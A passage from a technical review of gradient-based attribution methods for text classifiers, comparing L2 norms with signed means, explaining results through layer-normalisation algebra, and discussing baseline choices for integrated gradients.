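Masking experiments have to infer which tokens mattered. Bastings and colleagues avoided this by training classifiers whose decisive tokens they already knew. Their protocol has five steps:

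1. Add new tokens to the vocabulary, such as "#0" and "#1", that appear nowhere in the original dataset.
2. Sample texts from the dataset, insert the new tokens at random positions, and set each label according to a fixed rule. These extra texts make the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on texts that all contain the shortcut. The first classifier should be right almost every time, and the second should do no better than chance.
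5. Rank the tokens in these texts with each attribution method and see whether the planted tokens come first.

They tried three rules. Under the single-token rule, "#0" or "#1" alone determines the label. Under the token-in-context rule, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is present. Under the ordered-pair rule, both "#0" and "#1" appear, and the first one determines the label. For the two-token rules, they also inserted one of the special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a special token would not be a sign that a text was artificial.

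The classifiers learned the rules. Across nine combinations of dataset and rule, the lowest accuracy on the shortcut texts was 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for the LSTM. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%, so the rest of the text could not have produced the correct labels. This is stronger evidence about what the model used than a human annotator's opinion, though it covers only simple rules about particular words.

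The main measure is precision@k, where k is the number of planted tokens that make up the shortcut:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\,\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap \mathrm{planted}(x)\,|}{k}$$

Here D is the set of test texts and topₖ(x) contains the k highest-scoring tokens in text x. If a text has two planted tokens and only one is among the top two, its precision is 0.5. Bastings and colleagues also report the mean rank. This is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens.

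The table gives precision on SST2 (short film reviews), IMDB (longer film reviews) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Each cell lists the values for the single-token, token-in-context and ordered-pair rules, in that order, with gradients taken from the logit.

| | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, L2 norm of gradient | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
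| BERT, signed mean of gradient | 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.41, 0.38, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.45, 0.44 |
| BERT, gradient × input (dot product) | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| LSTM, L2 norm of gradient | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.56 |
| LSTM, signed mean of gradient | 0.28, 0.23, 0.28 | 0.25, 0.27, 0.20 | 0.59, 0.48, 0.60 |
| LSTM, gradient × input (dot product) | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.68, 0.88 |

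For BERT, the L2 norm found the planted tokens almost every time, while the signed mean found fewer than half. The signed mean scored between 0.34 and 0.46 when gradients were taken from the probability instead of the logit. The gap in average rank was even larger. In IMDB reviews with a single planted token, that token ranked 1 on average under the norm and 132 under the signed mean. A developer reading the top few words would usually have found the shortcut with the norm but often missed it with the signed mean.

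The norm was much less reliable for the LSTM. Its precision was near 0.5 on the two-token rules, which means it typically found one planted token and missed the other. On the toxicity data, the signed mean had higher precision than the norm under two of the three rules. The norm still had better mean ranks in both cases, at 2 against 6 for the single token and 13 against 21 for the ordered pair. With a single token, the norm often ranked the shortcut near the top but not first.

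Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make its gradients less noisy than the LSTM's, but they did not test this explanation. All their results come from one trained copy of each model, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

### The dot product in LSTMs

For the LSTM, the dot product was the best of these scores under most of the rules. Sushil and colleagues had found the same in 2020 with their synthetic medical documents. If the labelling rule used k words in a document, they took the k words with the highest absolute scores and measured how many were correct. The percentages for three of their LSTMs were:

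| | L2 norm of gradient | Sum of gradient | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hidden units, 50 embedding dimensions | 23.7 | 21.5 | 35.4 |
| 50 hidden units, 100 embedding dimensions | 38.2 | 33.5 | 50.2 |
| 50 hidden units, 50 embedding dimensions | 26.5 | 25.1 | 36.1 |

The dot product recovered roughly 10 to 12 percentage points more of the words than the L2 norm. The norm recovered only 1 to 5 points more than the sum. Ranking by absolute value may have helped the sum, because a word with a large negative sum still counted as important. In the shortcut experiments, such a word would have ranked at the bottom.

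The low percentages do not necessarily mean that the scores were unfaithful. Sushil and colleagues point out that their list of correct words was noisy. For "no signs of infection", for example, the list included "signs" and "of", although "no" and "infection" might be enough for the classifier. It also left out punctuation, which can show where a negation ends. Bastings and colleagues confirmed that their classifier needed the planted tokens, but Sushil and colleagues had no equivalent check.

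The masking results for LSTMs seem to conflict with these findings, since Atanasova and colleagues found a clear advantage for L2. But they took the norm of the entrywise product of gradient and embedding, while Bastings and colleagues and Sushil and colleagues took the norm of the gradient alone. The latter two papers also tested on planted or known words instead of masking. Neither tried the norm of the entrywise product, so how well it identifies such words in an LSTM remains an open question.

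### Comparing a sentence with its translation

*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, by Zaman and Belinkov, tests faithfulness without removing any words. The test is based on Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs that produce similar outputs. A sentence and its translation are similar inputs for a multilingual model, so a faithful method should give matching words similar scores.

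Zaman and Belinkov used multilingual BERT and XLM-R, another multilingual encoder, and trained three copies of each on the same kind of sentence-pair task as e-SNLI. They scored the words of each English example and of its Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations. A separate program matched the words between languages. If "8pm" corresponds to the German "20 Uhr", the scores of "20" and "Uhr" are added together and compared with the score of "8pm". The final measure is the average rank correlation:

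$$\rho = \frac{1}{4M} \sum_{c} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{Spearman}\big(\omega^{(i)}_{\mathrm{en}},\, \bar{\omega}^{(i)}_{c}\big)$$

Here M is the number of examples, c runs over the four other languages, ω contains the scores of the English words, and ω̄ contains the summed scores of their matches. When Zaman and Belinkov matched words at random, the correlations fell to nearly zero.

They also computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the English examples, which allows a direct comparison with erasure. For attributions of the top class's score, the results were:

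| | Correlation across languages | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.059 | 0.295 | 0.281 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.720 | 0.315 | 0.248 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.188 | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.610 | 0.310 | 0.267 |

In both models, the L2 norm produced far more consistent scores across languages than the mean. With gradient × input, using the norm instead of the mean raised the correlation from 0.056 to 0.707 in multilingual BERT and from 0.062 to 0.734 in XLM-R.

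However, a high correlation is weak evidence of faithfulness. Zaman and Belinkov also scored each word by the L2 norm of its embedding alone, without any gradient. This score does not depend on the classifier's prediction, yet its correlation was 0.697, higher than the 0.566 for the L2 norm of the gradient and close to the 0.720 for the winning method, which multiplies the gradient by the embedding. Some of that method's consistency may therefore come from the embeddings rather than from how the classifier used them.

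Embedding length may still carry useful information about importance. *NormXLogit* (2024) multiplies another token score by the L2 norm of the token's embedding and reports more faithful results than with that score alone. This supports using length as one factor in a score, but a score based only on length cannot explain why a classifier chose one label over another. The translation test is better at showing when a score fails. If translating a sentence almost completely changes a word's rank, as it did with the mean of gradient × input, the score is hard to trust as an explanation of either prediction.

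The erasure results show much smaller differences, and some favour the mean. For integrated gradients, the mean had better comprehensiveness than the norm in XLM-R (0.353 against 0.321) but worse in multilingual BERT (0.256 against 0.299). The standard deviations across copies reached about 0.03, so training the models again could change some of these comparisons.

Explaining the loss instead of the top class's score also changed whether the mean or the L2 norm did better in some cases. For gradient × input, the mean had better comprehensiveness, at 0.307 against 0.298 for the L2 norm. For integrated gradients, the mean had better sufficiency, at 0.231 against 0.280 (lower is better), and its score was the best of any method in the comparison.

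Zaman and Belinkov attribute the small differences to noise from the unnatural texts that erasure creates. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Atanasova and colleagues also masked words and still found large differences. But Atanasova and colleagues masked up to the entire text and measured task performance, while Zaman and Belinkov removed at most half the tokens and measured the predicted probability.

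### Absolute values matter more than the choice of norm

The results for saliency in Atanasova and colleagues and in Zaman and Belinkov appear to contradict the results so far. Saliency uses the raw gradient, and Bastings and colleagues found a very large difference between the mean and the norm of BERT's raw gradient. Yet switching saliency from the mean to L2 made almost no difference. The area went from 37.98 to 38.01 in the masking experiment with BERT on e-SNLI, and the correlation went from 0.568 to 0.566 in the translation test.

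Zaman and Belinkov's saliency takes the absolute value of every gradient entry before averaging. Its "mean" therefore amounts to the L1 norm, so the comparison is between the L1 and L2 norms. The nearly identical results of Atanasova and colleagues suggest that their saliency scores were also unsigned.

The missing signed mean appears in both papers under another name. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass at every ReLU so that only positive gradients get through. BERT and XLM-R use a different activation function, GELU, in their layers, so there is probably nothing for the method to change and it returns the ordinary gradient. In Zaman and Belinkov's results, guided backpropagation and saliency match to four decimal places whenever they use the L2 norm. The two methods together then give three ways of collapsing the same gradient:

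| | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across languages | 0.003 | 0.568 | 0.566 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.285 | 0.308 | 0.316 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.274 | 0.259 | 0.264 |

Removing the signs causes the large change in the first row. Once they are removed, the choice between the L1 and L2 norms has almost no effect. The masking experiment shows the same pattern for BERT on e-SNLI, where guided backpropagation with the mean had an area of 53.43, compared with about 38 for both versions of saliency.

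Bastings and colleagues also found little difference between the L1 and L2 norms when they tested them on planted shortcuts. Precision for BERT was the same under every rule. For the LSTM, it differed by at most 0.01, except for the single-token rule on toxicity, where L1 reached 0.29 and L2 reached 0.37. The evidence for L2 over the mean is therefore mostly evidence for using magnitudes instead of signed sums, at least for raw gradients. None of these papers reports an L1 norm for gradient × input or integrated gradients, so it is less certain whether the same holds for those methods.

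### A low score for shortcut detection

Confusing the two kinds of mean can have practical consequences. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), Pezeshkpour and colleagues evaluated how well attribution methods help people find misleading patterns in training data. In one experiment, they planted a single-token shortcut in SST2. According to Bastings and colleagues, the accuracy was only 12–13%, meaning the planted token rarely ranked first.

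Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the mean for both gradients and integrated gradients. They considered the L2 norm unsuitable because it has no sign, and they cited Atanasova and colleagues. In that paper, the mean of the gradient scored nearly as well as the L2 norm for saliency on e-SNLI with BERT, averaging 0.772 over the five properties compared with 0.781. But if that mean was an average of absolute values, the result doesn't support using a signed mean.

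Bastings and colleagues blame the aggregation for the low accuracy. This is plausible for the gradient, since the signed mean does badly in BERT in their own experiments. But it still found the single planted token in SST2 41–43% of the time, about three times as often as in the experiment with the low accuracy, so some other difference between the experiments probably contributed.

The argument is weaker for integrated gradients. In all their integrated gradients experiments, Bastings and colleagues summed the entries instead of taking a norm, which ranks tokens as the mean does. These summed scores found planted tokens less reliably than the L2 norm of the gradient, but the experiments do not show that taking the norm of integrated gradients would have solved the problem. The improvement from 0.188 to 0.610 in the translation test is more direct evidence that it would, although that test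 measures consistency rather than faithfulness.

### Use of the norm since 2022

Since then, researchers seem to have adopted gradient norms more often than they have retested them against the mean. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, chose the L2 norm for BERT because of the shortcut results. To find patterns across a whole dataset, they turned each text's scores into a vector with one position per vocabulary item, kept the five highest scores, and clustered the vectors.

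They first planted a two-token shortcut in SST2. Among the texts that the classifier assigned to one class, 227 contained the shortcut, and one cluster contained all 227 and no other texts.

The second test used a shortcut that occurs naturally, the numerical ratings in IMDB reviews. In a sample of 2,500 reviews that BERT had classified as negative, 245 contained a rating. Ebert and colleagues found a cluster in which 98% of the reviews had one, and it included half of the 245 reviews with ratings. Most of the rest had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring tokens. Because this test had no planted rule, there is no way to tell whether the classifier relied on other words in those reviews or the norm missed the rating.

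This extends the evidence for the L2 norm from artificial tokens to a real shortcut, but the experiment did not include a signed mean. Integrated gradients did poorly on the same reviews. For models that generate text, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) evaluates six methods, including the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient, gradient × input, and integrated gradients, but not the signed mean of the raw gradient.

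## Why does the signed mean do so badly in BERT?

The signed mean averages the gradient's entries, so positive and negative entries cancel. In BERT they probably cancel completely, because the model's first normalisation step removes any change along the direction that the signed mean measures. If so, the published scores contain little more than rounding error.

### Averaging is not the problem

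Atanasova and colleagues conjecture instead that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between them, while the L2 norm amplifies the large ones. But dividing by 768 shrinks every token's score by the same factor, so it cannot change their ranking. The mean absolute value, which also averages 768 numbers, does about as well as the L2 norm.

The signed mean also agrees less with human annotators. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, the mean of BERT's absolute gradient entries and their L2 norm both reached an average precision of 0.653 against the words that people had marked. The signed mean, which appears there as guided backpropagation, reached 0.413. The absolute values come from Captum, the library used in those experiments, whose Saliency class takes absolute values by default. ferret uses the same class for raw gradients, so summing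 its output over the dimensions gives an L1 norm under that default.

Suppose a token's gradient has 768 entries, each +1 or −1 at random. Its L1 norm is 768, but the positive and negative entries mostly cancel, so their sum is typically within 28 of zero. A second token, with entries of +2 or −2 at random, has twice the L1 norm, and its sum is typically within 55 of zero. Both sums are as likely to be negative as positive, so the second token ranks higher by sum only half the time.

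If one token in a 20-token text has entries ten times as large as those of the other tokens, the L2 norm always ranks it first. The signed mean ranks it first only when the sum of its entries is positive and large enough, which happens about 43% of the time. Otherwise, it usually ranks the token near the bottom. If the entries are only three times as large, the signed mean ranks the token first about 27% of the time.

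For single-token shortcuts planted in IMDB reviews, the signed mean's precision on BERT was far above chance, but its mean rank of 132 was no better than the 120 that Bastings and colleagues got from random scores on the LSTM. Both results would occur if the planted token ranked near the top in some reviews and near the bottom in others.

### Layer normalisation forces the entries to cancel

If the signs were random, the sum would be small but not zero. BERT's architecture suggests that even this small sum disappears. This is an inference from the algebra, and the papers discussed here do not make it.

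BERT adds three vectors for each token: the word embedding w, a position embedding p and a segment embedding s, which marks the sentence that the token belongs to. The sum h = w + p + s then goes through layer normalisation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)_j = \gamma_j\, \frac{h_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_j$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the entries of h, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a token has h = (2, 4, 9), the mean is 5, and subtracting it leaves (−3, −1, 4). Adding 10 to every entry gives (12, 14, 19), with mean 15, and subtracting that mean leaves (−3, −1, 4) again. The rest of the model receives the same numbers in both cases.

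The output f therefore stays the same when any constant c is added to all the entries. Differentiating with respect to c gives

$$f(h + c\,\mathbf{1}) = f(h) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j} = 0$$

where **1** is a vector of ones. The signed mean of the gradient is exactly zero for every token in every text. Nudging w has the same effect as nudging h, so this also holds for the gradient with respect to the word embedding.

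A computer will not return exactly zero, because standard single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits and adding 768 numbers leaves a small rounding error. The error tends to be larger when the entries are larger, and its sign is roughly arbitrary. A planted token with a very long gradient would then have one of the largest errors in the text. That error would be positive about half the time, so precision would be a little below one half.

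The published figures support this in two ways. First, BERT's precision stays close to 0.4 in all nine combinations of dataset and rule. If the sum were a small but real quantity, the same planted token would probably have similar gradients in different texts, and its sum would often keep the same sign. Precision would then depend on which sign was more common in each trained model. This may have happened in the LSTM, which has no layer normalisation as Bastings and colleagues describe it. Its precision varies widely between datasets, and a fair coin toss could not explain the 0.59 for single tokens in the toxicity data.

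The stronger evidence comes from switching from the logit to the probability, which only rescales a text's gradients and so should leave the token ranking unchanged. Bastings and colleagues report the same precision for both outputs when using the L2 norm or the dot product in BERT. With the signed mean, precision changes in six of the nine combinations, for example from 0.38 to 0.34 and from 0.41 to 0.44. Numerical error is the natural explanation, since nothing else should differ between the two rankings.

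The signed mean can also fail without layer normalisation. On SST2 and IMDB, it did even worse in the LSTM than in BERT. Ordinary cancellation can produce similarly poor results when the planted token's gradient is only moderately longer than the others.

### Scaling and the match with integrated gradients

Layer normalisation also divides by the standard deviation. Doubling every entry of h doubles both h − μ and σ, so the result is almost unchanged. It would be exactly unchanged if ε were zero, and in BERT's standard configuration ε is only 10⁻¹². Differentiating with respect to the scale gives

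$$f(a h) \approx f(h) \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \cdot \nabla_h f \approx 0$$

for any positive a. If "input" in gradient × input means the summed embedding h, every token's dot product is close to zero.

The same property has a consequence for integrated gradients with a zero baseline. The path from zero to the real input only rescales the embeddings, so the output is flat almost all the way. At a fraction α of the path, the embedding is smaller by the factor α, and a nudge of a given size matters 1/α times as much. The gradient there is g/α, where g is the gradient at the real input. Putting this into the sum over m steps gives

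$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} \approx h_{ij} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{m}{k}\, g_{ij} = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}\right) h_{ij}\, g_{ij}$$

The factor in brackets is about 5.19 for 100 steps and 7.49 for 1,000. It is the same for every token, so integrated gradients and gradient × input should rank tokens identically.

Bastings and colleagues found such a match in all nine combinations for BERT, where zero-baseline integrated gradients and gradient × input have the same precision to two decimal places. They observe that taking one step from the zero baseline or 1,000 makes no difference, but do not explain why. Switching from logits to probabilities also made no difference, as expected if the path is flat, because the factor p(1 − p) is then the same at every step.

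Both matches disappear without the flat path. With [MASK] as the baseline, switching from logits to probabilities lowered BERT's precision for single tokens in SST2 from 0.71 to 0.48. For the LSTM on the token-in-context rule, gradient × input scored 0.35 in IMDB and 0.68 in the toxicity data, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline scored 0.67 and 0.95.

The scaling argument cannot be the whole explanation, because one of its predictions does not fit the results. If each token's dot product with h were nearly zero, its computed value would be mostly rounding error, like the signed mean, and rankings would change with the number of steps and with the choice of logit or probability. But the precision of gradient × input is stable, and it varies between 0.29 and 0.59 across the nine combinations, so the dot products do not seem to be mostly rounding error.

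Two other arrangements would fit better. The code may have scaled the summed embeddings along the path but multiplied the gradients by the word embeddings alone, which would keep the two methods proportional without making the scores vanish. A coding error that evaluated every gradient at the real input would also make the methods agree. The formulas in the paper describe neither arrangement, and the published precision figures cannot distinguish between them.

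If the summed embeddings follow the path from zero, almost the entire change in the output happens in a jump next to the baseline. When the entries of h have a standard deviation of 0.05, the jump lies within roughly the first 0.01% of the path. The first of 1,000 steps is already at 0.1%, so the sum misses the jump. The scores would then add up to about zero even if the outputs at the input and the baseline differed by 0.45. Under completeness, the scores should add up to this difference, so comparing the two is a simple way to detect the error.

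### Where the gradient is taken

In BERT, "embedding" can mean the word embedding w, the sum h, or the output of the first layer normalisation, and papers rarely specify which. Bastings and colleagues write "input word embedding", which suggests w, but the match with integrated gradients is easier to explain if the path used h.

The table shows which properties follow from the algebra. In the last two rows, "embedding" means either the token embedding or its sum with any position embedding.

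| Gradient taken at | Entries sum to zero | Dot product near zero | Zero-baseline IG proportional to gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word embedding w | Yes | No | No |
| BERT, summed embedding h | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BERT, after the first layer normalisation | No | No | No |
| GPT-2, embedding | Yes | No | No |
| Decoder with RMSNorm, embedding | No | No | No |

The first row has an odd implication for gradient × input. Because h · g is close to zero and h = w + p + s,

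$$w \cdot g \approx -(p + s) \cdot g$$

A word's score is then the score of its position and segment embeddings with the sign reversed, because the output of layer normalisation depends only on the proportions of the three embeddings. Shrinking the word embedding therefore has the same effect as enlarging the other two. This may be part of why gradient × input finds planted tokens much less reliably in BERT than in the LSTM, which has no position embedding mixed in, though none of the experiments described here tests this.

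Software also differs on this point. ferret passes its own embeddings to the model through an input that BERT implementations normally treat as word embeddings, to which they then add position and segment embeddings. Captum's *Bert SQUAD Interpret*, a tutorial on a question-answering model, builds separate baselines for words, segments and positions, so the user can choose which of these embeddings change along the path.

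The choice can cause confusion even when the code works as intended. In an exchange reposted on Lightrun, a Captum user got separate attributions of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.07 for the three embeddings of the word "What", and expected them to sum to a combined score of 0.3861. A maintainer pointed to the layer normalisation that follows the three embeddings and suggested attributing to its inputs instead.

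### GPT-2 and RMSNorm

GPT-2 has no normalisation between the embeddings and the first layer. The summed embedding enters a running total, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Every layer normalises a copy of the stream before using it, and a final layer normalisation precedes the output. A constant added to every entry of a token's embedding stays in the stream, but each normalisation removes it from the copy, so the output doesn't change. The gradient's entries therefore still sum to zero.

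The scaling result does not carry over. Doubling the embedding leaves the first layer's output unchanged, but the model adds that output to a residual stream twice as large, so the embedding makes up a larger share of what later layers receive. Gradient × input can then be far from zero, and integrated gradients need not match it.

Many newer decoder-only models, including the Llama family, use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without first subtracting their mean. Before any learned scaling, it turns (2, 4, 9) into (0.34, 0.69, 1.55), but adding 10 to every entry changes the result to (0.79, 0.92, 1.24). Because adding a constant changes what the model computes, the gradient's entries don't have to sum to zero. The signed mean therefore measures the model's sensitivity to adding a constant to every entry, but that direction is arbitrary, and positive and negative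 entries can still cancel and make the mean small.

### Tests that would settle the question

The quickest test is to divide the absolute value of each token's summed gradient by the gradient's L1 norm. With 768 entries of random sign, the ratio is typically about 3%. If layer normalisation forces the sum to zero, the ratio should be well under one in a million. Repeating the calculation in double precision is a second check. A real sum would barely change, while rounding error would shrink by a factor of hundreds of millions and the tokens would rank in a different order.

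Another experiment would measure how much of the signed mean's failure comes from layer normalisation. The PyHealth library includes a replacement for layer normalisation that produces the same output but treats the mean and variance as constants in the backward pass. If this replaced BERT's first normalisation, the gradient's entries would no longer have to sum to zero. If the signed mean then found planted tokens much more often, the forced cancellation would have been the main cause. If precision stayed near 0.4, ordinary cancellation would be enough to explain the failure. The experiment would help diagnose the signed mean but not improve it as an explanation, because the modified gradient is no longer the model's true gradient.

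Bastings and colleagues propose their hypothesis about residual connections to explain why the L2 norm works so much better in BERT than in the LSTM. It would not explain why the signed mean fails in BERT, because the entries must sum to zero whether or not the later layers have residual connections.

Testing their hypothesis would require training new models, such as two multi-layer LSTMs, one with residual connections and one without, with the same shortcuts planted in both. Their own LSTM had a single layer. The hypothesis would be supported if the norm were clearly more precise in the version with residual connections. Comparing BERT with an LSTM is not enough to support it, because the two also differ in depth, pretraining and normalisation.

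## What should stand for an absent token?

Integrated gradients divides up the difference between a model's output on the real text and its output on a baseline, so what the scores mean depends on the baseline. If a film review is compared with a row of [MASK] embeddings, the scores measure what the words of the review add, while if it is compared with a lukewarm review, they measure what makes it more positive than the lukewarm one.

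A linear model shows how much the answer can shift. Suppose the output is the sum of w · xᵢ over the tokens, and three tokens contribute 3, 1 and −1. The second baseline below is a vector b for which w · b = 2, so each token receives w · (xᵢ − b):

| Baseline for every token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum of scores | Output minus baseline output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 − 0 |
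| Vector with a score of 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −3 | 3 − 6 |

The signed order stays the same because every token's score falls by the same amount. The order by absolute value reverses: token 1 drops from first to joint last, and token 3 rises from joint last to first. Token 2 changes from evidence for the class to evidence against it. Completeness holds in both rows, so it cannot show which baseline is better. The reversal matters in practice because some researchers rank by absolute value. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026), for example, uses absolute scores to find the important parts of a model's written reasoning.

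Taking the L2 norm of the attribution vector makes the ranking even more dependent on the baseline. Let w = (1, 1), and suppose two tokens have embeddings (2, 1) and (5, −6), with scores of 3 and −1. With a zero baseline, the norms are 2.2 and 7.8. The baseline (5, −5) also has a score of zero, so the signed scores stay at 3 and −1, but the norms become 6.7 and 1, which reverses the ranking.

In a nonlinear model, changing the baseline can even change the order of the signed scores. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), replacing the zero baseline with (4, 4) changes the score of x₁ from 1 to −3 and leaves the score of x₂ at 0, so x₁ now ranks below x₂.

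### Tokens that match the baseline

A token whose embedding equals the baseline always scores zero, however much it affects the output. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient whose recorded level is 0. With an all-zero baseline, none of the high-risk prediction is attributed to blood sugar, even though such a level would be fatal.

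The same can happen in text. Suppose a spam filter has learned that words outside its vocabulary, which it reads as the special token UNK, are a sign of spam. With UNK as the baseline, these words all score zero, so by completeness the scores of the other words must sum to the entire change in output.

A score of zero is correct if the token really is absent. But *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the baseline has to be a point in the input space, so a real input may have the same value as the placeholder for a missing one. *LIG* (2026) has a related problem inside a transformer layer. When a token serves as its own reference, its contribution to itself is zero by definition, so the method has to estimate that contribution separately.

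No ordinary word's embedding is exactly the zero vector or the vocabulary mean, so a milder form of the problem matters more for these baselines. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) warns that a constant baseline may overrate features far from it and underrate those close to it. A zero baseline would then favour tokens whose embeddings have large norms. Whether that is an error depends on the question, since a token far from the baseline may well account for more of the change in output.

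### The zero vector

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so zero corresponds to complete unimportance. This fits a network that learns its embeddings for the task at hand. But BERT learns its embeddings mostly in pretraining, by predicting hidden words, so a word whose embedding has a small norm may still matter for sentiment.

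Another argument for a zero baseline is that a network with no additive biases, and with activation functions that pass through the origin, outputs exactly zero when its input is all zeros. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* reports that the output is often near zero even with biases, and calls the choice of zero reasonable but arbitrary.

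This argument is weak for BERT. If the summed embedding is zero, the first layer normalisation returns its learned offset β. After a tiny step away from zero, it returns a vector of normal size, which causes the jump in output described earlier. The zero point is also partly a convention, since we could shift all the embeddings and have the model undo the shift without changing its behaviour.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) object in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that using zero assumes the zero vector carries no information. Their method trains a small network to replace as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same, and it learns the replacement vector at the same time. All texts share this vector, so it cannot store the content of any one of them, but it must be relearned for each model and dataset.

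### Special tokens and the vocabulary mean

Software adds [PAD] tokens to make the texts in a batch the same length, and normally masks them so that the model ignores them. This makes [PAD] seem a natural way to represent an absent token, and *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* still describes it as the typical baseline. But integrated gradients puts [PAD] embeddings in positions that the model attends to, which rarely happens in training.

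Two papers recommend [MASK] over [PAD], but for conflicting reasons. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) argues that the [PAD] embedding is untrained and could therefore lie close to some words and far from others. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) suggests that pretraining or fine-tuning may have updated it. Either could be true of a particular model, because only some embedding layers exclude the padding entry from updates.

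The case for [MASK] is that pretraining uses it to replace words of all kinds, so its embedding should ideally be no closer to one word than to another. But [MASK] stands for an unknown word rather than an absent one. In "an utterly [MASK] waste of time", the model can use the context to predict what the word might be. BERT's pretraining also hides only about 15% of the tokens in a text, so a baseline of only [MASK] tokens is unlike any of its pretraining inputs.

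Bastings and colleagues suggest that [MASK] may do worse than UNK as a replacement token in LIME because fine-tuning updates UNK but never uses [MASK]. However, UNK stands for a word missing from the vocabulary, and such words may be informative, as in the spam example.

The case for [MASK] is stronger in some newer models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it as the baseline for Steerling, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model trained to fill in masked tokens, even in texts where most tokens are masked. Through this training, [MASK] comes to represent "no information" at a position, which no token does in ordinary next-token models. The paper also describes the path from [MASK] to the real token as passing through states seen in training, but this is true only of the two endpoints, because training never mixes the [MASK] embedding with a word's embedding.

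The vocabulary mean avoids the objection about the zero point because it shifts with the embeddings. It also has the smallest average squared distance to them of any point. If embeddings scatter independently around the mean, a typical token is about √2 times as far from another random token as it is from the mean. But the mean corresponds to no token, and training doesn't teach the model to treat it as empty.

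### Keeping some tokens fixed

A baseline need not replace every token. For a translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues set all the embeddings to zero except those of the start and end markers. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) likewise keeps BERT-style markers fixed: [CLS] (from which the classifier usually reads its answer), [SEP] (which separates or ends sentences) and any [PAD]. Because these tokens equal their baseline, they score zero.

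The blind spot is useful for markers such as [CLS], because every input contains them and a developer rarely wants to know how the output would change without them. Replacing [CLS] in the baseline could also attribute much of the change in output to it, leaving less for the words. Completeness still holds when the markers are kept, because f(b) is now the output for a text that includes them.

Deleting unwanted scores afterwards differs from keeping those tokens fixed in the baseline. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) studied which parts of a prompt lead Phi-3 models to label it as a test or as real use. It used a zero baseline for the input embeddings, then masked out the attributions of the instructions that asked for the label. Suppose the output rises by 5 along the path and the instructions account for 2. The remaining scores add up to 3 instead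 of 5, and they still depend on gradients from points where the instructions were only partly present. Keeping the instructions fixed would have avoided both problems.

### Should the output at the baseline be near zero?

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline's output is near zero. Completeness then makes the scores add up to roughly f(x), so one can read them as shares of the output itself. Sinha Roy and Kundu used this criterion to choose between [MASK] and [PAD], with baselines of different lengths:

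| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All [MASK] | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All [PAD] | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

For 25 tokens or more, [MASK] meets the criterion and [PAD] does not. For a single token, both fail by about the same amount. A developer should therefore check the baseline at the length of the text being explained.

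How well these numbers measure neutrality depends on what the output is, which the table labels only "model output". The values can't be probabilities, because some are above 1. If they are differences between the two logits of a sentiment classifier, the values for 100 tokens correspond to probabilities of 0.52 for [MASK] and 0.75 for [PAD], so [MASK] is much closer to neutral. If they are single logits, they are weak evidence of neutrality, because the probability also depends on the other logit. For example, logits of 0.05 and −2.95 give the first class a probability of 0.95.

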